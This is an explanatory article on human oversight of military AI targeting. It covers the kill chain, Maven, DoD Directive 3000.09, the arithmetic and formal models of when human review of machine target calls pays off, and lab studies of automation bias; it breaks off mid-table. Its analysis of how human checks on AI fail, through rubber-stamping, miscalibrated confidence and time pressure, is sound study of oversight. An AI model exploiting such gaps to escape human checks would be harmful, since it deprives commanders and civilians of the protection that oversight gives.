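# Human judgment over military AI: why less reliable systems need more human checking, and when checking works

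## What people decide when weapons and targeting software are automated

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and propose targets, and some weapons can now choose and attack a target after launch without anyone steering them. Human judgment over military AI means the decisions people still make in such attacks: whether to use force at all, against what, where, when and with which weapon. Governments have discussed this issue at the United Nations since 2014.

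The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed amount. Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", under which a person understands each use of force and can direct or stop it. People in this debate often argue that the less reliable a system is, the more a human must intervene. This is harder to apply than it sounds, because an attack involves many separate decisions, and machines can take over some of them and not others.

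### The steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official 2018 targeting manual, *JP 3-60*, lists these steps, and the Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* gives the sequence's colloquial name, the "kill chain".

Suppose an enemy truck carries a missile launcher somewhere in a stretch of farmland. Analysts once had to watch hours of drone video to find it. Image-recognition software can now scan the video and mark anything that resembles the launchers in its training images. Fixing the target means establishing where and what it is. Software can compute a similarity score and match the picture with radio signals from the same spot, but a person still has to determine whether the object might be a crane lorry, whose it is and who is standing next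 to it. Tracking, which means keeping the truck in view, is mostly routine work for a machine.

Software can then list which aircraft are in range, suggest a munition and estimate the blast. A commander has to decide whether the launcher is worth attacking, whether the attack would be lawful, and whether to wait until the truck has left the village. During the strike, a guided missile steers itself for the last few seconds. Afterwards, software can compare images from before and after, and a person judges whether the attack hit the intended target. This last step is easy to neglect, and a burnt-out lorry can look much like a burnt-out launcher, so a mistaken identification may never be recorded as a mistake.

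The best-known American software for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in every one of its regional commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). An encyclopedia article, *Project Maven*, says the display marks potential targets with yellow boxes and friendly forces or no-strike zones with blue boxes, and that the system can send a human decision to fire straight to a weapon. Before Maven, staff collected the data, processed it, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, covers a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, worked with technology companies to change this process. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*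 quotes CSET as saying the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would allow 3.6 seconds for each if one person made them in sequence.

So far, AI has helped most with the early steps of targeting. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models and can now handle 5,000. It says AI is also speeding up the "find and fix" steps that come before anyone authorises a strike. The military says commanders still make the final decision, but Manson worries that their staff have less and less chance to cross-check the information commanders receive. The pressure on those checks will probably grow. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), summarising another Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved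 a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more AI in designating targets.

### Kinds of weapon, and the "loop"

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. It does not fire weapons, and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, which it classifies by who selects the target.

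| Class of weapon | Who selects the target | Common name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks one target or a specific group | Human in the loop | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | Human on the loop | Phalanx, a ship's gun against incoming missiles, in automatic mode |
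| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon, and nobody can intervene after launch | Human out of the loop | Arguably Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars |

The directive also counts supervised weapons as autonomous because, like unsupervised ones, they can select and engage targets without further input once an operator activates them. Its categories only roughly match the "loop" terms, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. In general use, a human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can stop an attack that otherwise proceeds, and a human out of the loop can do neither after launch. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous under the directive because a person chose its target before launch, even though nobody can call it back.

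A weapon's class doesn't depend on how advanced its technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes of the Pentagon's definitions. Harpy dates from the early 1990s. The Altius, a much newer drone from the American company Anduril, can find and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that its users operate what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A change of orders could therefore put the same drone in a different class.

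It can also be unclear what counts as a "specific target group". The phrase covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model". A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful whether the commander selected them.

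DiNapoli (2026) observes in *The End of the Loop* that "in the loop" is popular because it simplifies people's part in an automated process. But the phrase applies equally to an officer who has studied a target for an hour and one who has clicked "approve" after three seconds.

### Dividing the work

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task so that people and machines each do the part they do better. With Maven, the software scans far more imagery than any staff could and marks possible targets, which an analyst compares with other intelligence. A commander then decides, and the software passes on the order. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by an American expert committee, warns that such a team will not outperform people or AI working alone unless the people can predict what the system will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions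 using its input and control it in time. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team" because he thinks it misleads users about what the software is. He would prefer designers to think of powerful tools that serve people. The committee kept the word but said that it does not give the software equal authority or responsibility.

Having control of a weapon is different from exercising judgment over its use. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN talks, gives the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little or no judgment, because he approves its recommendations by reflexively pressing a button. A system can also carry out a person's wishes by taking control away. One US Air Force system takes over the aircraft when the pilot is about to fly into the ground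 and returns control once the danger has passed, as the pilot would have wanted.

People can exercise judgment long before an attack. The designers of a Harpy-type drone decide which radar frequencies will count as a target, and testers find out whether an airport's radar sets it off. Planners pick an area and an hour in which they expect only military radars to be transmitting, and a commander decides whether to launch. If the drone has a radio link, an operator may still be able to abort the attack. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sorts these opportunities into control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and interaction with the weapon while it operates.

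The weakness of early judgment is that the facts can change. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) acknowledges that an autonomous weapon may engage specific targets the operator did not know about when activating it. The American paper of 2018 would class even a hit on the authorised target as an "unintended engagement" if the two sides agreed a ceasefire between authorisation and impact. A person exercising judgment during the attack can take account of such changes, given enough time and information. According to a NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies report, a person has meaningful control only if they are free to choose, can affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and can predict what the system will do and how its surroundings will affect it.

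### How machines err

Reliability is how often a system gives the right output under stated conditions. The conditions matter because software that recognises tanks in the desert may do badly in snow, and because enemies use decoys and jamming to cause errors. An error can be a false alarm, where the system classifies a non-target as a target, or a miss, where it fails to recognise a real target. How much damage each does depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined objects that really are targets.

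Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles in the farmland, and 20 of them are missile launchers, a base rate of 2 percent. The software correctly flags 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 18 launchers, misses 2, and flags 49 of the 980 harmless vehicles. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, because the software sorts 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. Yet 49 of the 67 vehicles it flags, nearly three in four, are harmless.

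At an enemy depot where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same software produces 450 correct flags and 25 false alarms. About 95 percent of its flags are right, even though its overall accuracy is lower than in the farmland, at 92.5 percent. A commander can therefore learn very little from a single accuracy figure about how far to trust the next flag. A person who reviews only the flags also cannot catch the launchers the software misses, which number 2 in the farmland and 50 at the depot.

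An attack on a correctly flagged target can still be unlawful. The law of war places three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry it out to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. A false alarm mainly risks a breach of distinction, whereas attacking a real launcher parked beside a school raises questions of proportionality and precautions. The United States' *Implementing International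 Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) presents this existing law as a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. The United States holds that the machine need not make the legal assessments itself, because people can confine it to places and targets they have already assessed.

### How people err when they check machines

Automation bias means following a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an analyst might approve a "launcher" flag despite seeing grain spill from the back of the vehicle, or notice a launcher on the video and let it go because the software drew no box around it. An operator who accepts a wrong output without any contrary evidence does not necessarily show automation bias, since they may have had good reason to trust the machine.

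Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, which is rejecting a machine's output when it is right and there was good reason to follow it. In the farmland case, an analyst who has seen a run of harmless lorries may start dismissing flags without looking, and so dismiss the 18 real launchers along with the 49 false alarms.

### Three readings of the claim

"The less reliable the system, the more a human must intervene" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

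The claim that less reliable systems need more human checking can mean that more checking is worth the time it takes when a system errs more. A flag has a 73 percent chance of being a false alarm in the farmland and about a 5 percent chance in the depot. If checking a flag takes equally long in both places, and the reviewer can tell lorries from launchers, each check in the farmland prevents about fourteen times as many wrong strikes as one in the depot. The United States argues the converse, that as engineers improve autonomous functions, using them will be more appropriate than manual control in more situations.

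The claim can also be that operators actually contribute more when the system makes more errors. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asserts that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. If so, operators may contribute least where checking is most valuable. Settling the question requires observing operators at work, because the arithmetic doesn't show how they behave.

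The claim that less reliable systems need more human checking can also mean that a human check makes an unreliable system acceptable to field. US procedure gives this idea some support, since a weapon that can engage only targets an operator has selected is exempt from a senior review that many autonomous weapons must pass. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, set a demanding test in the Association of Defense Communities' *Push For AI in Battle Met with Calls for Caution* (2026), saying people must be confident that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough to keep people in control. Whether a check makes a system acceptable depends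 on how many errors remain after it. A reviewer who caught four in five of the farmland's false alarms, and never rejected a real launcher, would still approve strikes on about ten harmless vehicles along with the 18 launchers.

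## Formal models: how much checking an unreliable system needs

Whether a human check is worth making depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the reviewer notices, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Engineers and economists have put these quantities into formulas. Anyone using the formulas has to state how good the reviewer is, and people who call for more checking often don't.

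### When a review pays

Suppose software calls an object a target, and a reviewer can either examine the call or let the strike go ahead. Let p be the share of "target" calls that are right. The reviewer catches a share h of the false calls and wrongly rejects a share m of the true ones. Let F be the harm from striking a harmless object, M the loss from letting a real target go, and r the burden of one review, all measured in the same unit.

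A call is false with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer then catches it with probability h, so a review saves (1 − p)hF on average. It always costs r, and it also costs pmM on average because the reviewer sometimes throws away a real target. Review therefore pays when

(1 − p)hF > r + pmM

Collecting the terms in p gives

p < (hF − r) / (hF + mM)

If the machine is right more often than the threshold on the right-hand side, the drawbacks of reviewing its calls outweigh the benefits. In the table, F is 100, M is 10, r is 1 and m is 0.1, and only the reviewer varies.

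| Reviewer | False calls caught (h) | Threshold for p | When review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 79/81, about 0.975 | Unless at least 97.5% of calls are right |
| Inattentive | 10% | 9/11, about 0.82 | Unless at least 82% of calls are right |
| Rubber-stamping | 1% | 0 | Never |

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the reviewer. If a machine is right nine times in ten, each check by the careful reviewer saves 8 units on average and uses 1.9. A check by the inattentive reviewer saves 1 unit and still uses 1.9, so the force would do better to spend that time elsewhere.

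Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile only if the chance that the output is right is below a threshold, which is 1 minus the error rate that remains after review, minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If the threshold is zero or less, review is never worthwhile. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard version of the rule, which assumes a perfect reviewer. In that version, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. With the costs above, a perfect reviewer would be worthwhile until the machine was right 99 percent of the time.

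The weights given to a wrong strike (F) and a lost target (M) are judgments, and they greatly affect the thresholds. If a commander sets F at 1,000 instead of 100, the inattentive reviewer's threshold rises from 0.82 to 0.98, and even the rubber-stamping reviewer becomes worth having below 0.82. This is the best argument for insisting on a human check even when it catches little. On a ship under missile attack, losing a target can mean that a missile hits the ship, so M might be 1,000 while F stays at 100. The careful reviewer's threshold then falls to 0.44, so review is worthwhile only when most of the machine's calls are wrong.

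### The same software with fewer targets

The farmland and the depot differed only in their base rate, yet a much larger share of the software's calls were right at the depot. The value of a review therefore changes with the base rate too. For example, software might recognise 90 percent of targets and raise a false alarm on 10 percent of other objects. If it examines 1,000 objects at a base rate of 20 percent, 80 of its 260 calls are false, and p is 0.69. At a base rate of 2 percent, 98 of its 116 calls are false, and p is 0.16.

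With the same software, a check by the careful reviewer is now worth about 66 units per call, net of its costs, up from 23. The value of a check by the inattentive reviewer rises from about 1 unit to 7. That is still less than a third of the careful reviewer's 23 units in the easier setting, so a greater need for checking doesn't make up for bad checking.

### How much of the outcome comes from the operator

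The review rule takes the reviewer's catch rate as given. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) instead calculates how much of the outcome comes from an operator who makes the best possible use of the machine's advice. Its main example is an autonomous weapon that detects every object in an area and classifies each as a target or as "noise", something that only resembles a target. The operator combines this classification with separate information to decide whether to engage, and can overrule the machine in either direction.

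Douer and Meyer describe both the machine and the operator with signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well an observer tells two kinds of object apart, here targets and harmless objects. The observer gets a reading from each object, and the readings for each kind follow a bell curve. Targets give higher readings on average, but the curves overlap, so some harmless objects give higher readings than some targets. The observer's sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d' of 0 the observer can only guess. With a cut-off midway between the peaks, an observer sorts 69 percent of objects correctly at a d' of 1, 84 percent at 2 and 93 percent at 3.

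The best cut-off is usually somewhere else, because it depends on how rare targets are and how serious each kind of mistake is. It also changes with the machine's classification. With the software from the previous example and a base rate of 20 percent, an object has a 69 percent chance of being a target after a "target" call and a 3 percent chance after a "noise" call. In Douer and Meyer's worked case, a mistake about a harmless object counts two-thirds as much as a mistake about a target. An ideal operator would then engage after a "target" call even if their own reading was three times as likely to come from a harmless object as from a target. After a "noise" call, they would engage only if their reading was at least 24 times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless object. As the machine gets more accurate, these two cut-offs move further apart, and the operator's own reading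 changes the decision less often.

To turn this into a number, Douer and Meyer use entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. A decision that could equally well go either way has an entropy of one bit, like a coin toss, and a decision that always goes the same way has none. Call the operator's decision X and the machine's classification Y. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the machine's classification. The human share of the outcome is the second divided by the first:

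human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The human share is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, because knowing the machine's classification then removes all uncertainty about the operator's decision. It rises to 1 when the operator's decisions have no connection with the machine's classifications, since knowing them removes none of that uncertainty. Between these extremes, the share is not proportional to how often the operator departs from the machine. If the machine calls half of all objects targets and the operator departs from its classification one time in ten, equally often in each direction, the human share is 47 percent. With one departure in a hundred, it is 8 percent.

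Douer and Meyer prove two propositions about this share. First, it falls steadily as the machine's sensitivity rises, and rises steadily with the operator's sensitivity. Second, if both value the outcomes alike, the human share approaches 0 as the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the operator's grows without limit, and approaches 1 as this ratio shrinks towards 0. The proof uses the fact that the pair's combined sensitivity can't exceed the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. A machine with a d' of 3 and an operator with a d' of 1 can together reach at most 3.16, so the operator can add little. If both have a d' of 1, they can reach up to 1.41.

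In the worked case, one object in five is a target. The human share of the outcome falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is almost zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the machine is less than a third as sensitive, the human share is nearly 100 percent. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 percent when both are good and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor. The software in the base-rate example has a d' of about 2.6, so an operator who could sort three in four objects correctly without help would supply only about a fifth of the outcome.

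Douer and Meyer also calculate that when a machine is three times as sensitive as its operator, the human share is normally under 10 percent, but it rises to 40 or 50 percent if the two use very different cut-offs. An operator who is far more reluctant to attack than the designers assumed can therefore have a large influence despite having poorer information. The arrangements that armed forces describe as having a human in the loop and on the loop can also give exactly the same share, because the operator has the same information and the final say in both. The only difference is that doing nothing stops the attack when the human is in the loop and lets it proceed when the human is on the loop. Douer and Meyer leave time out of the calculation, however, so it doesn't capture how this difference matters when an operator runs out of time to decide.

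The share measures how much an operator influences the outcome, whether that influence is good or bad. An operator who approved strikes by tossing a coin would score 100 percent. The share also does not settle legal or moral blame. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops measures for single past events, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares the theoretical share with how people behave.

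### Why reviewers catch less as machines improve

In the review rule, h and m are separate constants. Signal detection theory links them, because a reviewer who demands stronger proof that an object is a target will catch more false calls but also reject more real targets. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the evidence cut-off with the highest expected value. A checker should require more evidence before changing anything when errors are rarer.

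The effect is large, as the table shows for an ideal reviewer. This reviewer has a d' of 2 and independent information, knows exactly how often the machine is right, and counts a wrong strike as ten times as bad as a lost target.

| Machine's calls that are right | False calls the reviewer catches | Real targets the reviewer rejects | Wrong strikes per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 96% | 40% | 12 |
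| 95% | 75% | 9% | 12 |
| 99% | 44% | 2% | 6 |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 69 to 95 percent removes five-sixths of its false calls, but the number of wrong strikes stays the same. The benefit is fewer lost targets, which fall from about 277 to 89 per thousand calls. The reviewer's catch rate falls because a flawless reasoner gives more weight to a better machine, not because the reviewer is lazy or biased.

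*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a similar result for checking time, using the search theory that Bernard Koopman published in the 1940s. The chance of having found an error rises quickly in the first minutes of a check and then more and more slowly. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the checker misses it. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes when one draft in ten is wrong and under one minute when one in a hundred is wrong. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. Checking is worth the time only when the error rate is above 0.85 percent. Beyond that point, the best checking time grows only with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold rise in errors adds 11.5 minutes. The exact figures depend on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time,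 as Lijo's tests with other search curves confirm.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer bears the full consequences of mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker chooses how much to delegate to an AI and how hard to check it, weighing personal effort against personal rewards, which may differ from the employer's. The payoff changes linearly with the amount delegated, so the best choice is normally to delegate everything or nothing. A very small difference in workers' ability to spot errors can therefore determine whether they check carefully or not at all. If an armed force designed its procedures around reviewers catching 80 percent of errors, a slight change in workload or software might make that rate drop abruptly.

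Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call a related problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that people who check an AI that rarely fails spend nearly all their effort on correct outputs, so it costs more and more to keep them checking. Simple arithmetic shows how fast the cost can rise. If an employer rewards reviewers only for the errors they find, and a careful check catches 80 percent of errors, the reward for each error must be worth 125 times the effort of one check when one output in a hundred is wrong, and 1,250 times when one in a thousand is wrong. An organisation might even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests another solution, which is to use AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses so that people know which outputs to examine.

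### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, a study sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Muric and Minton (2026) divide classification work between software and people. Their classifier gives each item a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it belongs to the class of interest. The software rejects items that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper threshold, and sends everything in between to a person.

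If all mistakes count equally, a review is most useful at a score of 0.5, where it prevents half an error on average, compared with a twentieth of an error at 0.95. A force with limited staff should therefore start with scores near the middle and work outwards, with each further review worth less than the one before. Yu, Liu and Zhang prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) that returns diminish in this way even when some mistakes are worse than others, as long as reviewing one case doesn't change the value of reviewing another.

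Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 items whose scores clustered near 0 and 1. With 20 percent of the items going to people, the best thresholds gave an F1 score of about 0.93. F1, which is 1 for a perfect system, combines the share of accepted items that are right with the share of right items the system finds. They estimated a higher F1, above 0.985, for their company's record-matching software when fewer than 3 percent of pairs went to a person. They had no correct answers to compare with, so they calculated this estimate by assuming the software's scores were accurate. They also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

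When one kind of error is worse than the other, the range of predicted probabilities that need review is no longer centered on 50 percent. Yu and colleagues studied software that predicts when a river will get too warm for salmon. They set the penalty at 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" needs review when it has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" needs review when that chance is above 33 percent.

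The review rule leaves out a third option, which is to ignore the machine's call and not strike. Let p now be the chance that a particular call is right, and keep the original values for the other quantities. The expected loss is (1 − p)F for striking without review, pM for ignoring the call, and r + (1 − p)(1 − h)F + pmM for having someone review it. With the careful reviewer, review has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 0.72 and 0.975. Below 0.72, ignoring the call is better. With the inattentive reviewer, review is never the best option. At these values, a reviewer has to catch at least 21 percent of false calls for review to be the best option at any p.

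This changes the conclusion about the software that was right in only 16 percent of its calls. Striking on every call would produce an average loss of about 84 units per call. Careful review would reduce that to 18, but ignoring the software would reduce it to less than 2. Review looked valuable earlier because it was compared only with striking on every call. The result depends on how bad each error is assumed to be. If losing a target were as bad as a wrong strike, careful review would be best for any p between 0.19 and 0.88.

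### What the models take for granted

In Douer and Meyer's model, the operator has information that the machine lacks, such as a picture when the machine relies on radio signals. In practice the operator may be looking at the same image with a box drawn on it, and whatever fooled the software may fool the operator too. Two observers who each have a sensitivity (d') of 1 can together reach 1.41 if their errors are unrelated. With an error correlation of 0.5, they can reach at most 1.15, and if they always err together, the second observer adds nothing. One remedy is to record the person's judgment before revealing the machine's and then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent judgments in this way over showing people the AI's advice, where the result depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad.

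Yu and colleagues show that human review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review, and that a less accurate reviewer lowers it. In the salmon study, the break-even point for reviewer accuracy was 93 percent. The software alone was right 92.7 percent of the time. Adding simulated reviewers who were right 90 percent of the time lowered that to 91.3 percent, while reviewers who were right 95 percent of the time raised it to 93.6 percent.

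The ideal operator also knows how accurate the machine is, which is hard to establish when errors are rare. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without a single mistake to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Armed forces will seldom have that many varied images of an enemy's missile launchers. Overestimating the machine's accuracy does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is appears to save 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once later repairs are counted. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewed another AI's briefs. When he gave the reviewer an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure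 through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

An accuracy figure is valid only for the conditions of the test. In 2021, according to Military Times, a US Air Force general described how an experimental target recogniser performed on images from a different sensor. The original sensor looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, and the new one looked for several from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the Defense One article that first reported the remarks, says the program was correct about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence.

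That program's scores were badly calibrated. Scores are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the calls scored at 0.9 are right. Two-threshold routing relies on calibration, because a wrong call with a high score never reaches a person. Bad scores can also mislead the people who do check. Suppose 1,000 "target" calls are each scored at 0.9, but only 250 are right. The ideal reviewer from the table above, with a d' of 2, would approve about 3 wrong strikes if they knew this, but about 110 if they believed the scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a signal detection analysis, finds that people can sometimes decide better with a less accurate AI if its confidence is a better guide to when it is wrong.

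Software can try to detect that conditions have changed. Yu and colleagues added a check that compares new data with the training data and sends unfamiliar cases to a person. When they moved their salmon software to ten other river stations, its error rates were between 34 and 83 percent, and the check flagged every day of data at every station. The warning was sensible, but it meant people had to review everything. Full human review was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming that reviewers were perfect and there were enough of them. A force that has sized its staff for the usual number of doubtful cases may not have enough reviewers when the software fails.

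Reviewers also need enough time. The goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour allows one person 3.6 seconds for each. If it takes a minute on average to find what is wrong with a false call, Lijo's search curve implies that 3.6 seconds of checking catches 6 percent of false calls. Catching 80 percent would take about 97 seconds per call. Adding staff solves this in principle, but reviewers may be scarce when calls are most numerous. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the delay that each review imposes on other cases in the queue, and finds that review is worthwhile only when the risk of error is above a level that accounts for this delay. In the review rule, a busy hour that raises the cost of a review from 1 to 20 lowers the careful reviewer's threshold from 0.975 to 0.74, so the reviewer would be right to let through calls they would have examined on a quiet day.

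### Which readings the mathematics supports

Under the review rule, checking is worth more when a system errs more, because the net value of a review, hF − r − p(hF + mM), rises linearly as p falls. Each extra false call per hundred adds 0.81 units to the value of a review by the careful reviewer and 0.11 to one by the inattentive reviewer. But once the calls are bad enough, it is better to stop acting on them than to add more human checking.

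Douer and Meyer's propositions support the claim that operators contribute more when the system makes more errors, but only for an ideal operator who has independent information and knows how good the machine is. Laboratory experiments are needed to show how closely real operators match this ideal. A larger contribution also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. When the machine and the operator are both poor, the outcome is poor even though 60 to 80 percent of it comes from the operator.

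Even when the review rule favors a human check, the system may still be too unreliable to field. The rule compares checking with not checking, but whether a system is acceptable depends on how many errors remain. With a base rate of 2 percent, the careful reviewer cuts wrong strikes from 98 to about 20, a very large benefit for the effort. The same reviewer approves about 16 strikes on real targets, so more than half of all approved strikes still hit something harmless. Lonkar treats whether to check and whether to field the system as separate questions, and lets a system run automatically only if tests show that each critical kind of error stays below a limit set in advance.

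Suppose a force accepts at most one wrong strike in every twenty it approves. At a base rate of 20 percent, a reviewer who wrongly rejects a tenth of real targets would have to catch 89 percent of the false calls. At a base rate of 2 percent, the same reviewer would have to catch 99 percent. When calls are less reliable, the reviewer therefore has to be better at telling false calls from real ones, and having the same reviewer check more calls doesn't achieve that.

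## Laboratory experiments: how operators respond to machine errors

The ideal operator in the formal models knows how often the machine is wrong and checks it accordingly, but real operators have to judge this for themselves, often while doing several other jobs. Psychologists test how well people manage by giving volunteers a simulated machine, planting errors in its output and counting how many the volunteers catch.

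### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work at a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than those with the variable one. People whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

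The changes in reliability probably kept operators alert. If people were just saving attention by looking less often at a more reliable machine, the group with alternating reliability should have done about as well as the two constant groups combined, but it did much better. Targeting software may stay equally reliable for weeks and then become less reliable when it snows or the enemy brings out new decoys. By then its operators will be less alert, like the constant groups.

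Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies in which people made errors while using automation, six of them from health care. They concluded, as quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), that people showed more automation bias with an aid that was "constantly highly accurate" than with one whose accuracy varied. This finding is the main evidence for the common claim that high reliability weakens monitoring, but it compares constant accuracy with varying accuracy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of higher average accuracy. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

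Before Lyell and Coiera's review, most researchers thought automation bias occurred only when people did several tasks at once, as in the flight simulator. The review found it in single tasks too, typically when people had to diagnose something and checking the machine's answer was complicated. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher or a crane lorry is such a task. Giving an analyst no other duties may therefore not be enough to make them a good reviewer.

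The evidence that a worse machine can produce better results by keeping its users alert is too weak to justify degrading military software. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which recruiters assessed job applicants with the help of either a better or a worse AI. Recruiters with the worse AI did better on one measure, which used their stated confidence. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that this difference only just reached statistical significance, after the analysis included additional controls, and doubts that it would replicate. The recruiters also read different descriptions of the two AIs, which may have affected their effort more than the AI's accuracy did.

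### Displaying information or recommending a target

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, tested whether the form of the machine's help matters. Eighteen people matched enemy units with friendly artillery, using aids that were right 60 or 80 percent of the time. One aid displayed relevant information and left the choice to the participant. Three others recommended decisions, some more directively than others.

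When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. When the 80 percent reliable aids were wrong, accuracy fell more with the three that recommended a decision than with the one that displayed information. At 60 percent reliability, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users the underlying information instead, or at least a way to inspect it. Users who receive a finished answer can skip comparing the distances on a map, which is when they would probably notice one that looks odd.

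Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used the same task with 100 young adults. A map showed three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six artillery units and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to choose which artillery unit should attack which enemy unit. Only artillery could attack, and only enemies within 20 kilometres. The closest pair had priority, and distance from the headquarters settled ties. The aid recommended one pairing, and participants could click an "Information" button to see the distances behind it.

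| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
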